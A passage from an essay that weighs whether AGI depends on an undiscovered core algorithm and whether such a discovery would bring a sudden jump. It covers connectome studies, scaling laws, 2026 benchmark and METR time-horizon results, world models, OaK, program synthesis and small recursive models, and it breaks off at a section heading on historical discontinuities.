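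The difficulty of reverse-engineering the 6502 is much weaker evidence that building AGI is hard. A small team designed the chip in a few years, so how hard it is to recover a design from measurements is a poor guide to how hard it is to produce one. Jonas and Kording also mention a way around the problem: "If the brain is actually simple, then a human can guess a model" and test it. If the brain is not simple, they say, guessing may never succeed. How far off an understanding is therefore depends partly on whether a simple core algorithm exists, and someone who is unsure about one should be unsure about the other.

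### What wiring maps have explained

Neuroscientists now have large wiring maps of brains. In 2024, a team from Harvard and Google published a map of about a cubic millimetre of human cortex, with about 57,000 cells and 150 million synapses, the junctions between neurons. The same year, a large collaboration published the wiring of an entire adult fruit fly brain, which has nearly 140,000 neurons. In 2025, researchers published a map of a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex, with about 500 million synapses. They had also recorded the activity of about 75,000 of its neurons while the mouse watched videos.

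Researchers have already learned some things from these maps. In the mouse, neurons that respond to similar features connect to each other more often than one would expect from their positions. In the fly, Janne Lappalainen and colleagues (2024) took the wiring of 64 types of neuron involved in seeing motion and built an artificial network with the same connections. The map did not include the electrical properties of the cells, so they adjusted these until the network could detect motion. The activity of the simulated neurons then agreed with measurements from 26 earlier studies. The wiring was informative because the researchers had a good idea of what the circuit was for, whereas the methods in the chip experiment did not use any such knowledge.

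Maps of the connections in the cortex do not yet explain how it learns. A map records the connections at one moment, while a learning algorithm determines how they change with experience. Two maps of the same tissue at different ages would help, but mapping destroys the tissue.

Scientists can map even a small neural circuit and still not understand how it works. Neuroscientists have had a wiring diagram for the worm *C. elegans*, which has only 302 neurons, since 1986, and they still can't simulate everything the worm does. Byrnes quotes a history of neuroscience which says that, after decades of work, researchers knew how the thirty or so neurons that control rhythmic movements in a lobster's stomach connect but could not fully explain how they produce the rhythm. Byrnes says he has not checked this. In a 2026 essay for the American Academy of Arts & Sciences, the neuroscientist Surya Ganguli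 writes that "we are only beginning to understand our mental reality". The second premise looks right if it refers to a full account of how neurons produce thought.

### A missing idea

The physicist David Deutsch agreed in 2012 that the necessary understanding was missing, but he did not infer that it was far away. In *Creative Blocks*, an essay in the magazine Aeon, he wrote that AGI research had made no progress in six decades. He was certain that AGI is possible, because a universal computer can simulate any physical process, including a brain. But he thought nobody knew what to program, since philosophers had not yet explained how people create new explanations.

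Deutsch blamed the lack of progress towards artificial general intelligence on the theory that minds learn by extrapolating from repeated experience. For most of his life, every year on the calendar had begun with 19, so a mind that only extrapolated would have been astonished when the year 2000 came. He expected the change because he knew how calendars work. Deutsch follows the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that people guess at explanations and then criticise them. He thought that neither neuroscience nor computer science would reveal how people do this.

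Yet Deutsch ended by partly agreeing with those who expected AGI soon. He thought it plausible that a single idea was missing, though it would have to be "one of the best ideas ever". He reasoned that humans can create explanations and apes can't, so the ability must lie in the small difference between their DNA. This argument has the same weakness as Nielsen's calculation, because the part unique to humans may depend on a great deal that they share with apes. Deutsch's position is still consistent, since he accepts the first premise in a strong form but rejects the inference from "we do not understand this" to "we will not understand it for a long time".

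Deutsch's diagnosis has not held up as well. A system that learns to predict text can also learn the rules of the calendar, and so predict that 2000 follows 1999. LLMs, which start as text predictors, have now helped settle famous problems in mathematics. Deutsch could answer that a proof is not an explanation, and the length of Alpöge's readable version, a quarter of a million pages, would give that answer some support.

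### A theorem about learning from human behaviour

Some researchers think they can prove that AGI is far off, rather than infer it from the state of science. In *Reclaiming AI as a theoretical tool for cognitive science* (2024), Iris van Rooij and her co-authors say they formally prove that creating systems with human-like cognition is "intrinsically computationally intractable". A problem is intractable if the time needed to solve it grows faster than any fixed power of the problem's size. They conclude that any AI systems built in the short run are "at best decoys".

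The proof concerns an imaginary engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who wants to produce human-like behaviour by learning from examples. Each example pairs a situation with something a person did in it. She can use any learning method and draw as many examples as she has time for, but she needs a method that finishes in a feasible time. Her method has to find a program *A*, no longer than some limit *K*, that satisfies

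Pr[*A*(*s*) ∈ *B*ₛ] ≥ |*B*ₛ| / |*B*| + ε(*n*)

*s* is a situation described in *n* bits, *B* is the set of all possible behaviours, and *B*ₛ is the set of behaviours that would be human-like in that situation. The fraction on the right is the success rate of a random choice. The margin ε(*n*) can be tiny, provided it shrinks no faster than some fixed power of 1/*n*. Suppose 10 of 1,000 possible behaviours would be human-like, so a random choice succeeds 1% of the time. If *n* = 1,000 and the margin is 1/*n*, the program has to succeed only 1.1% of the time. The method doesn't have to find such a program on every attempt. These requirements are so low that it would be remarkable to prove nobody can meet them.

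The proof, which Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, sets out before criticising it, connects Ingenia's task with a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance:

1. A source produces pairs, each consisting of a string of bits and a single extra bit. Either some short, fast program always predicts the extra bit from the string, or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss. The problem is to determine which. In 2022 Shuichi Hirahara proved results from which it follows that no efficient method can do this in general, given a standard assumption about hard problems.
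2. Suppose Ingenia had a learning method that worked. Call each string a situation and each extra bit a behaviour, and give the pairs to her method.
3. Test the resulting program on new pairs. If a perfect short program exists, her method should find one that beats chance. If no short program can beat chance, hers can't either.
4. The test therefore solves Perfect-vs-Chance efficiently. Since that is impossible, Ingenia's method cannot exist.

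The mistake is in step 2. Ingenia's method only had to learn from human behaviour, but the proof applies it to pairs from any source that a program can sample quickly. The extra bit might be the output of a cryptographic function designed to be unpredictable. A method could fail on such pairs and still learn human behaviour very well, since what people do is highly structured. If the method must work on every such source, the proof is valid, but it shows only that some functions are too hard to learn from examples, which computer scientists have known since the 1980s.

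Guerzhoy tests the proof by replacing "human behaviour" with "image recognition". The same steps would then prove that no computer can learn to classify the photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection, although neural networks have done so since 2012. They would even rule out learning to tell bright pictures from dark ones. A particular problem can be easy even if it belongs to a type that is hard in general, as some logic puzzles are because of their special form.

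Guerzhoy doubts that the proof can be repaired by arguing that people can carry out any algorithm, including cryptographic ones, and that human behaviour therefore contains the hard cases. People have little working memory and would need pen and paper for such a calculation, and learning might become much easier if the examples included what they wrote down. If the examples left out a secret key, nobody could predict the result, but that would not prevent anyone from building a mind. He also notes that any real learning method favours some patterns over others, so a proof would have to show that no such preference suits human behaviour.

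Even if the proof were sound, the theorem would also fail to support a conclusion about the near future. Intractability describes how learning time grows as situations get longer without limit. It doesn't determine how long learning takes for situations of the length that people actually encounter. Guerzhoy does not claim to have shown that learning human cognition is feasible. The question is as open as it was before the theorem, so the theorem adds no weight to the second premise.

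### Building without understanding

Engineers could avoid the first premise by copying a mind without understanding it, or by building something that works and explaining it later. *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand* (Cannon, 2011) recommends copying, since scanning lets people simulate systems they do not understand. The simulated chip, for example, ran Donkey Kong from a wiring map that did not explain the processor. But the simulation also relied on knowing exactly what a transistor does, and neurons come in hundreds of types whose behaviour varies. Copying a human brain would be a huge project that outsiders could watch, so it is unlikely to be a sudden discovery.

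Byrnes defends the second way in *Building brain-inspired AGI is infinitely easier than understanding the brain*. He accepts that parts of the brain may be practically impossible to decipher, because evolution uses whatever works. He cites a 1996 experiment in which Adrian Thompson used artificial evolution to design a circuit on a programmable chip. The circuit had only 37 logic gates and exploited physical quirks of the chip, so it ran differently on supposedly identical chips. Evolution has had hundreds of millions of years to build such tricks into brains.

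Byrnes argues that a builder can ignore most of these details, because what a circuit usefully does is much simpler than how it does it. The lobster's thirty neurons produce a steady rhythm, which a programmer can generate with one line of code. Byrnes thinks that whenever a brain circuit does something useful, people can find out what it does and why that helps, then write their own code for it. He makes an exception for instincts, which may be a jumble of responses that happened to help more often than they hurt. He expects the main principles of human intelligence to be easier to understand than the nervous system of a 100-neuron worm, because intelligence is a definite target, whereas any detail of the worm might be an accident or an adaptation to some rare event.

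This argument is convincing about the parts that carry out the procedure, but less so about the procedure itself. One line of code can replace the lobster's neurons because engineers already knew how to produce a rhythm. Nobody knows how to write a program that learns as much as a child does from a child's experience, and stating that goal clearly does not show how to achieve it. Byrnes believes researchers already vaguely understand the cortical algorithm, but he calls this belief a "not-terribly-justified gut feeling".

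Deep learning, the use of neural networks with many layers, is better evidence, because its developers succeeded without even a good explanation of why their procedure worked. Older theory suggested that a model with more adjustable weights than examples would memorise the examples and do badly on new ones. In 2016 Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues trained ordinary image networks on pictures with random labels, and the networks learned all the labels. The networks were therefore large enough to memorise their examples, yet they did well on new pictures when trained with correct labels. The usual theory could not explain this, although such networks had dominated image recognition for four years.

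Developers have also been wrong about why particular methods work. Batch normalisation, a 2015 technique that rescales the signals inside a network during training, quickly became standard. Its inventors thought it helped by keeping the distribution of those signals stable. Three years later, researchers at MIT deliberately made the signals unstable again, and the networks still trained well. In 2020 Google researcher Noam Shazeer reported that some small changes to the Transformer improved it, offered no explanation, and attributed their success to "divine benevolence". Neuroscience has not explained why these methods work either. Artificial neural networks are loosely modelled on biological neurons, but *The New Associationism* (2026), which defends AI as a possible model of human learning, acknowledges that today's systems use learning algorithms with "no known biological implementation".

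So the first premise is false if it refers to a full scientific account of cognition, or even to a theory of why a learning algorithm works. It still holds if it means only that someone has to understand enough to write down a procedure worth testing. But the lobster, the worm and the wiring maps are weak evidence of how far off that understanding is. The argument seems strong because one premise requires only a modest kind of understanding, while the other shows that a much more demanding kind is far off.

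Deep learning researchers could make progress without a theory by changing one thing, training the network again and checking whether it made fewer mistakes. This method would not guide them towards a core algorithm whose parts only work together, because somebody would need enough insight to assemble all of it before the first useful test. That is also the kind of algorithm whose discovery would come with the least warning. Trial and error usually produces visible progress along the way, so its success in deep learning gives only limited support to people who expect AGI to appear suddenly. The more sudden they expect the discovery to be, the more it would depend on the kind of insight that Schwartz and Deutsch thought was missing.

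## Whether the core algorithm is already in use, and what the alternatives have shown

Deep learning researchers may already have found the core algorithm through trial and error. On this view, the algorithm is a large general-purpose network trained by gradient descent (repeated small changes to the weights that reduce error) and reinforcement learning, and today's systems need only more computing power, data and engineering to become AGI. This view is much harder to dismiss than it was ten years ago, although several of the researchers who did most to make it plausible do not hold it.

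### The scaling view

People who hold this view often start from *The Bitter Lesson*, a short essay in which Sutton (2019) concluded from seventy years of AI research that general methods that take advantage of computation are the most effective in the end, "by a large margin". He attributed this to the falling cost of computation. Researchers who treat their computing power as fixed can improve a program only by adding human knowledge to it. But much more computing power becomes available soon after a typical project ends, and methods that can use it then overtake the hand-crafted ones. In chess, for example, programs that searched enormous numbers of moves beat programs built around what grandmasters know.

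Sutton's essay recommends a type of method but does not claim that any particular one will reach AGI. The independent writer Gwern Branwen went further in *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), arguing that once researchers have a network design that keeps improving with size, they can get general intelligence by training ever larger versions on enough varied data. He was reacting to GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion weights that could pick up simple tasks from a few examples in its input without being specifically trained to do so.

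Jared Kaplan and colleagues had measured the improvement earlier that year in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They found that a model's average error in predicting text, *L*, falls with training compute, *C*, roughly as

*L*(*C*) = (*C*₀ / *C*)^α, with α ≈ 0.05

where *C*₀ is a constant. Ten times as much compute therefore multiplies the error by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89. An 11% reduction sounds small, but the pattern held over many orders of magnitude, so developers could predict a larger model's error before they paid to train it. The formula does not predict which abilities come with a lower error, however, and the curve depends on the algorithm. As *Foom & Doom 1* points out, Kaplan and colleagues found different curves for Transformers and for an older network design. An undiscovered algorithm could have a far better curve than either.

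Since 2024, developers have also relied heavily on reinforcement learning with checkable problems. The model writes many attempts at a problem, a program marks each one right or wrong, and training makes the successful ones more likely. Models trained this way learn to reason at length before they answer. Scott Alexander's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* lists this method as the latest of six landmarks since the 1950s, after the first neural networks, networks with several layers, modern deep learning, the Transformer, and chatbots trained on human feedback. Alexander argues that new paradigms have been useful when an old one stopped improving with scale, and that LLMs are still improving with scale.

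### Test results in late 2026

Recent test scores are the best evidence for the scaling view.

| Test | Earlier best score | Latest score |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | 3% (o3, May 2025) | 95.8% (GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard setup | under 1% (March 2026) | 79% (Claude Fable 5.2, November 2026) |
| FrontierMath, Tier 4 | about 5% (July 2025) | 97.6% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) |

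The AI researcher François Chollet designed the ARC-AGI tests so that memorising would not help. In the first two versions, each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after some change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-3 is interactive. As the blog Noqta explains, it puts an AI system into a game with no instructions, rules or stated goal, and the system has to work out what counts as progress. People can solve all the games.

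*Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes ARC Prize, the foundation that runs these tests, as verifying that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3. That run used a setup adapted to OpenAI's models. Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup, so the software around a model accounts for a good deal of the result. QbitAI reported in September that Epoch AI, the research group that runs FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems with known answers, had declared its hardest tier saturated, meaning it no longer separates the best models.

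Work on long tasks shows the same trend. The nonprofit METR times people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then gives the tasks to AI models. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Bloom, Broadley and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time people typically take for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), the best models now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months, which is about tenfold growth per year. The LessWrong post *METR Time Horizons* gave the same rate early in 2026, up from about threefold per year before 2024, and predicted that growth would slow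 in 2026 or 2027, though it had not slowed by November.

The growth rate is more certain than the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long people take to do the tasks and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error in those times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Equal steps on METR's chart also do not represent equal gains in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

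### Failed predictions about what LLMs cannot do

Several critics predicted that LLMs would never be able to do certain things, and some of them were wrong. For example, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told Lex Fridman in a January 2022 interview that no text explains that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table, so even a "GPT-5000" trained on text would never learn this. Within about a year, chatbots were answering such questions correctly.

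LeCun later added a mathematical argument. If a model has a probability *e* of going wrong at each word, the probability that an answer of *n* words is entirely right is

P(correct) = (1 − *e*)ⁿ

A model that produces text one word at a time can still complete long tasks because it can detect a mistake and go back to fix it, as models trained with reinforcement learning often do. They couldn't do a week's worth of programming otherwise. If errors were independent and nobody could repair them, a model with a 1% error rate per word would get a 100-word answer right 37% of the time and a 1,000-word answer right about once in 23,000 attempts.

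Chollet's argument against LLMs is harder to judge. He had argued for years that they mostly retrieve memorised patterns and cannot adapt to really new problems, and their poor scores on the first ARC-AGI test supported him. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored 76% on it, or 88% with much more computing power. Chollet accepted that this was a real advance in adapting to new tasks, but suggested that o3 was in effect searching through possible programs written in ordinary language, which was close to what he had recommended. The result counts as a success for LLMs if one considers long reasoning part of the original method, and otherwise as evidence that they needed another idea.

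These failures are a good reason to distrust further confident predictions about what LLMs will never do. But a critic may be wrong about a specific limitation and still be right that LLMs are missing something.

### Tasks that nobody can check automatically

The strongest current evidence that AI is still missing something comes from tasks without a clear right answer. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to keep improving quickly but see a "growing chasm" between its performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They had leading AI agents carry out open-ended AI research and write papers about it, and expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers.

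METR's November update suggests the same. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI ability, and its staff considered none of the tests useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The report's explanation is that reinforcement learning works well when a program can check the answer, but is harder to apply when success is vague or takes a long time to confirm, as when a scientist chooses a new research direction.

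Figures from inside AI companies are also lower than the test scores might suggest. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents complete 46% of research tasks that take two to four hours and 79% of the checks on training runs, but fail 75% of complex coding tasks related to running trained models. The coding result does not fit the chasm well, because one can usually test whether code works. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) announced that the company had an automated "research intern" for well-defined tasks of up to a few days, while people still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue.

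Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares such internal figures with METR's chart. He estimates from the chart that the best model available on 1 September should succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take a person 26.7 hours. For work inside OpenAI, the figure was about 12 minutes, which is 133 times shorter. When he compares the same models on both sides, the ratio falls to 33. But he had to extrapolate METR's horizons from a different index of ability, and he lists the objection that some of the companies' tasks may have been impossible, which would lower anyone's success rate.

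The gap is consistent with both views. Someone who believes in scaling can say that open-ended work lacks a good training signal and that developers will find substitutes, such as models trained to judge other models. Someone who thinks an idea is missing can reply that people have no automatic grader either, yet a young scientist learns which projects are worth starting after seeing perhaps a few dozen succeed or fail.

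A gap can also grow while both sides improve. Kapoor and colleagues' results show that open-ended research is behind, but repeated measurements are needed to know whether it has stalled. The researchers plan to run their tests regularly.

### Learning after deployment and from few examples

The young scientist can do this because people keep learning as they work and learn a lot from each case. Developers usually freeze an LLM's weights before releasing it. After that, the model can use new information only by reading it, in the current conversation or in notes it saved earlier. An employee who worked like this would start every day with the same skills and memories as on the first, plus a folder of notes. Good notes help a great deal, but many skills are hard to write down.

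Developers could let the weights keep changing, but new training tends to overwrite what the network knew before, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. The network can also lose its ability to learn. Shibhansh Dohare, Sutton and colleagues demonstrated this in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (2024). They trained an image network on thousands of tasks in a row, each requiring it to tell two kinds of picture apart. It got 89% right on an early task but only 77% by the 2,000th, about as well as a network with no hidden layers. When they kept resetting a small fraction of the least-used units to random values, the network went on learning. This simple method solved one part of the problem, at least in small networks, but it did not give the network a way to choose what to remember.

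Learning from few examples is easier to quantify. A child hears fewer than 100 million words by the age of 13, while developers train leading LLMs on tens of trillions, more than 100,000 times as many. LeCun often uses driving as an example. According to IT之家's *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026), he said in Seoul in October that any teenager learns to drive with a few hours of practice, but nobody has built a car that can drive itself everywhere.

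A fairer comparison would include the years the teenager had already spent looking at the world. LeCun thinks those years explain the difference. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that he argued at a conference in Paris that a child learns more about the world by watching it than the biggest chatbot does from all the text online. He usually calculates that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and that the eyes send the brain about 2 megabytes per second, which adds up to more than 10¹⁴ bytes, about as much as the largest text collections. But what a child sees is nearly identical from one moment to the next, so most of those bytes contain little new information. Children who are born blind receive none of this visual data and still learn to speak and reason. This suggests that people use data more efficiently than LLMs, and it is evidence against LeCun's view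 that video is the missing ingredient.

Once trained, LLMs can learn quickly in another sense. ARC-AGI-3 compares the number of actions a system takes with the number people take, so a high score requires the system to learn an unfamiliar game efficiently. LLMs' scores rose from under 1% to 79% in eight months, which is strong evidence that they can learn new things from little experience, at least in small games within one session. ARC-AGI-3 does not test whether they could build up skill over months in a messy job.

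### What researchers think is missing

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, is among those who think the fewest breakthroughs are still needed. In January 2026 he said that AGI might need one or two more. His candidates were learning from a few examples, continual learning, better long-term memory, and better reasoning and planning. He has also said that scaling will be at least a key part of the final system and could be all of it.

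Ilya Sutskever, who helped start the age of scaling as a co-founder of OpenAI, said in a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that an age of research was returning. He thinks the basic problem is that models generalise much worse than people. He compared them to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and wins contests, but will probably have a less impressive career than a gifted student who practises for 100 hours.

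Sutton, whose essay many supporters of scaling quote, thinks that LLMs depend too much on imitating people. He argues that they learn what a person would say rather than what happens in the world when they act, and that they have no goal for judging whether an action was good. Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, and expects AGI to combine deep learning with programs that a computer can search for and reuse. LeCun said in Seoul that the next breakthrough would come from systems that understand and predict the physical world, not from LLMs.

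Byrnes takes the most extreme position of the six. In *Foom & Doom 1*, his test of AGI is whether AI could write a business plan, found a company and build it to a billion dollars in yearly revenue without human help. He believes LLMs will never do this, however much their developers enlarge or adjust them. He also thinks one real AGI design could learn any job without special development, just as a person can try an unfamiliar remote-controlled robot and improve within a few hours. He does not argue for his prediction about LLMs in that essay, but says we will probably find out quite soon whether it is right.

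Most researchers in the best-known survey shared these doubts. In March 2025 a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence reported that 76% of 475 respondents, mostly academics, thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. They answered before any of the scores in the table above, when reasoning models were new or did not yet exist. The wording was also ambiguous, since someone who expected AGI from LLMs plus one modest improvement could have answered either way. By contrast, Byrnes guesses that more than 95% of people who work on AI alignment, safety and governance think LLMs are on a smooth path to superintelligence. He says many of them agree in principle that the algorithms might change, but then answer every other question as if they won't.

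### World models

If the core algorithm is not in use, one of the existing alternatives might contain it or come close. LeCun's alternative has the most funding. He left Meta and founded AMI, which has raised $1.03 billion according to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026).

AMI works on world models, systems that predict the consequences of actions. 蒋 (2026), in *追逐通用人工智能，世界模型多头并进*, traces the idea to the psychologist Kenneth Craik, who proposed in 1943 that the mind contains a small model of reality with which it can try out actions in advance. As an example of what LLMs might lack, the article describes a language model that researchers trained in 2024 on turn-by-turn directions for New York taxi journeys. It gave sensible routes but did badly on detours, apparently because it had not learned an accurate map. The article also quotes the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who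 complains that "world model" has come to stand for everything current AI lacks, and that nobody knows exactly what such a model should represent.

LeCun's version is more specific. A system that tries to predict every pixel of a video wastes effort on details that nobody could predict, such as the exact movement of leaves. In his joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), the network predicts a summary of what comes next. One part, the encoder *E*, turns the present scene *x* into a list of numbers. A second encoder *E*′ does the same with the later scene *y*. A predictor *P* receives the first list and possibly an action *a*, and training tries to minimise

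‖*P*(*E*(*x*), *a*) − *E*′(*y*)‖²

which is the squared distance between the predicted summary and the real one. The encoders can leave out the leaves if that makes the summary easier to predict. They could also cheat by giving every scene the same summary, which would make every prediction perfect and useless, so developers add restrictions to prevent this. To choose an action, the system imagines the results of many possible ones and picks the one whose predicted summary is closest to that of the goal.

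Before LeCun left, his colleagues at Meta trained such a model, V-JEPA 2, on more than a million hours of video and then on only 62 hours of data from robots. Robot arms using the model picked up unfamiliar objects in new surroundings and put them down elsewhere in 65–80% of attempts. This is impressive for so little robot data, but far from general intelligence. Tech Times reports that May 2026 papers by researchers close to LeCun supported the training target but found current models still brittle. The system consists entirely of deep networks trained by gradient descent, so if it succeeds, part of the core algorithm will already have been in use.

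### Sutton's OaK design

Sutton's proposal, OaK ("options and knowledge"), would change more. It has no separate training phase, and every part learns continually from the system's own experience. Each weight has its own learning rate, which the system adjusts according to whether faster or slower learning would have reduced its errors.

Suppose an OaK robot lives in a building. It would build up abstract knowledge in five steps:

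1. It forms a feature, a pattern that it can recognise, such as "the door is open".
2. It sets itself the task of making that feature occur.
3. It learns a way of acting that achieves this, along with when to stop. Researchers call such a routine an option.
4. It learns a model of the option, for instance that opening the door takes ten seconds and gives access to the corridor.
5. It plans with that model, so it can think about opening doors without thinking about each movement of its arm.

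The results suggest new features, and the cycle repeats. If it works, the robot would discover concepts without a human supplying them.

OaK is a design rather than a working general system. Researchers have built several of its parts on a small scale, but Sutton has acknowledged that it needs deep networks that can learn continually and reliably, which do not exist yet. The resetting method from the plasticity experiments is a step towards them. A compact idea can still be far from a compact program. For example, each of OaK's five steps takes a sentence to describe, but the first, finding useful features, is an old unsolved problem.

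### Program synthesis

Chollet and the entrepreneur Mike Knoop founded the company Ndea in 2025 to combine deep learning with program synthesis, in which a computer searches for a program that fits some examples. For an ARC puzzle, the program might be "find the largest shape, turn it blue and move it to the bottom". The search needs only a few examples, and each candidate program either reproduces them exactly or fails, so testing is quick.

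The difficulty is the number of possible programs. With 100 basic operations, there are 100¹⁰ = 10²⁰ programs of ten steps. Deep learning could help by suggesting promising operations. If a network could narrow the choice to three at each step, only 3¹⁰ = 59,049 programs would remain. Chollet thinks people reason similarly, with intuition guiding a deliberate search.

The approach has worked on ARC puzzles. SOAR, by Julien Pourcel and colleagues, won second prize in ARC Prize's 2025 paper awards. In SOAR, an LLM proposes programs and then trains on the record of its own searches. The system solved up to 52% of ARC-AGI-1 without a programming language designed for the puzzles. Because SOAR still depends on an LLM, it is much stronger evidence for adding search to LLMs than for replacing them.

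### Small recursive models

The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), released by the Singapore company Sapient in June 2025, looked much more like the sudden discovery of a simple algorithm. It had only 27 million weights and reportedly solved 41% of ARC-AGI-1 after training on about 1,000 puzzles. Sapient attributed this to a brain-inspired design in which a slow module plans and a fast module works out the details. Online discussions of the model received millions of views.

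ARC Prize then took the model apart. ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* first confirms that the result was mostly real. On hidden puzzles, HRM scored 32% on ARC-AGI-1, at a cost of about $150, but only 2% on the harder ARC-AGI-2. The testers then changed one part at a time:

- They replaced the two brain-inspired modules with an ordinary Transformer of the same size. Without any tuning, it came within about 5 percentage points of HRM.
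- They varied the outer loop, which feeds the model's answer back in so that it can improve it. One extra pass raised the score by 13 points, and going from one pass to eight doubled it. The loop mattered most during training. A model trained with up to 16 passes did over 15 points better than one trained with a single pass, even when both answered in a single pass.
- They removed all the training puzzles except the 400 on which they would test the model. It had seen the worked examples for these, though not the answers. The score fell only from 41% to 31%, so HRM had mainly learned those particular puzzles and little that carried over from others.
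- They reduced the number of rotated, flipped and recoloured copies of each puzzle. With 300 copies, the model did almost as well as with 1,000.

HRM also received a code number for each puzzle instead of the worked examples, so it could not attempt a puzzle whose number it had never seen in training. A person who understands ARC puzzles can start on a new one immediately.

Later work confirmed that the two modules were unnecessary. Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau's Tiny Recursive Model still improved its answer repeatedly, but with a single network of 7 million weights. It scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2, according to ARC Prize. It has similar limits. In *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1*, Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues (2025) found that about 11 points of its ARC-AGI-1 score came from voting over 1,000 altered copies of each puzzle, and that it solved nothing when they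 replaced the puzzle's identifying code with a blank or random one.

CompressARC, by Isaac Liao and a colleague, trains a small network from scratch on each puzzle, without using any others. It puts description length to practical use by looking for the shortest description of the puzzle. ARC Prize reports that it scores 20–34% on ARC-AGI-1 and about 4% on ARC-AGI-2. These models show that a tiny network can solve some reasoning puzzles with no pretraining on text, which is evidence against the idea that only scale matters. But none of them can do anything else, and they are now very far behind LLMs on ARC-AGI-2.

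HRM also shows how a discovery might be misunderstood at first. Outsiders with the code took about two months to find that the score was roughly right but the widely repeated explanation for it was wrong.

### One missing idea, several or none

The case for a single missing idea is that the main gaps may have one cause. A mark of right or wrong contains at most one bit of information. A model can collect thousands of these marks a day from short mathematics problems, but each copy can collect only about four a year from research projects that take three months. A system that learns mainly from final marks will therefore be slow to acquire judgement. A good apprentice learns much more from each project by working out which decisions caused the result and what would have happened if they had chosen differently. A method that let AI do the same could improve judgement, learning after deployment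 and learning from few examples at the same time. Sutskever's diagnosis that models generalise badly fits this possibility well.

The rival programmes make it seem more likely that several ideas are missing than just one. LeCun wants to change what a network predicts, Sutton wants to change when it learns and from what, and Chollet wants to change the form in which it stores what it has learned. These changes are compatible, and each might supply something the others lack. None has yet produced a system that beats LLMs across a wide range of tasks, so there is no experimental reason to think any one of them is the missing core algorithm.

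It is also possible that nothing fundamental is missing. Since 2022, LLM developers have closed one supposedly permanent gap after another by combining gradient descent and the Transformer with mostly known ideas. They might close the next ones with better notes, longer tasks and models that grade open-ended work. AGI would then come from a long series of improvements, with no single moment of discovery.

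The evidence favours something between the last two possibilities. Current methods can do research mathematics and week-long programming tasks, so they probably contain some of the core of intelligence, which Byrnes comes close to denying. But they need 100,000 times as many words as a child, and experts reject the research papers they produce, so they are probably not yet the best general learning algorithm there is. Developers therefore most likely need to add one or more improvements in how AI learns from scarce and delayed feedback to the methods they already use. If performance on open-ended tasks stays flat while scores on checkable tasks approach their limits, Byrnes's view will become considerably more plausible.

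## Whether the discovery would cause a sudden jump in capability

If somebody finds the missing improvement, or a complete core algorithm, AI might leap ahead within weeks, or it might keep improving at about the same rate as before. The history of other technologies gives a first idea of how likely a leap is. People have recorded the speed of ships, the height of buildings and the power of explosives for centuries, and one can check each record for a single advance that broke the trend.

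### How often technologies have jumped

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) collects such records and measures each jump in years of earlier progress. In the researchers' example, a technology stood at 600 units five years ago and had been gaining two units a year, and a new invention now reaches 800. Those 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate. Subtracting the five years that passed gives a discontinuity of 95 years. The researchers call a discontinuity large if it exceeds 100 years, and robust if the earlier trend was clear enough that the new point plainly departs from it.

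The researchers examined 38 trends and found that 20 contained a jump of more than ten years' progress. Twelve contained a large, robust jump, and ten events caused all of these jumps. They had picked the trends because they looked likely to contain jumps, so 12 in 38 is more like an upper limit than an average. About 1.4% of the new data points in a trend were large, robust jumps.

The size of a jump depends on how one extends the old trend. The steamship *Great Eastern*, launched in 1858, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. If one assumes ships had been growing at a steady rate, it came some 400 years early. But the growth of naval ships had been accelerating, and on a curve that accounts for this, it came only 11 to 13 years early. The size of a jump also depends on what is measured. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) gives the example of the first transatlantic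 telegraph, which was an enormous advance for short messages but took 16 hours to send 98 words. For messages longer than about 1,400 words, a ship would have been faster.

### Explosives, superconductors and AI

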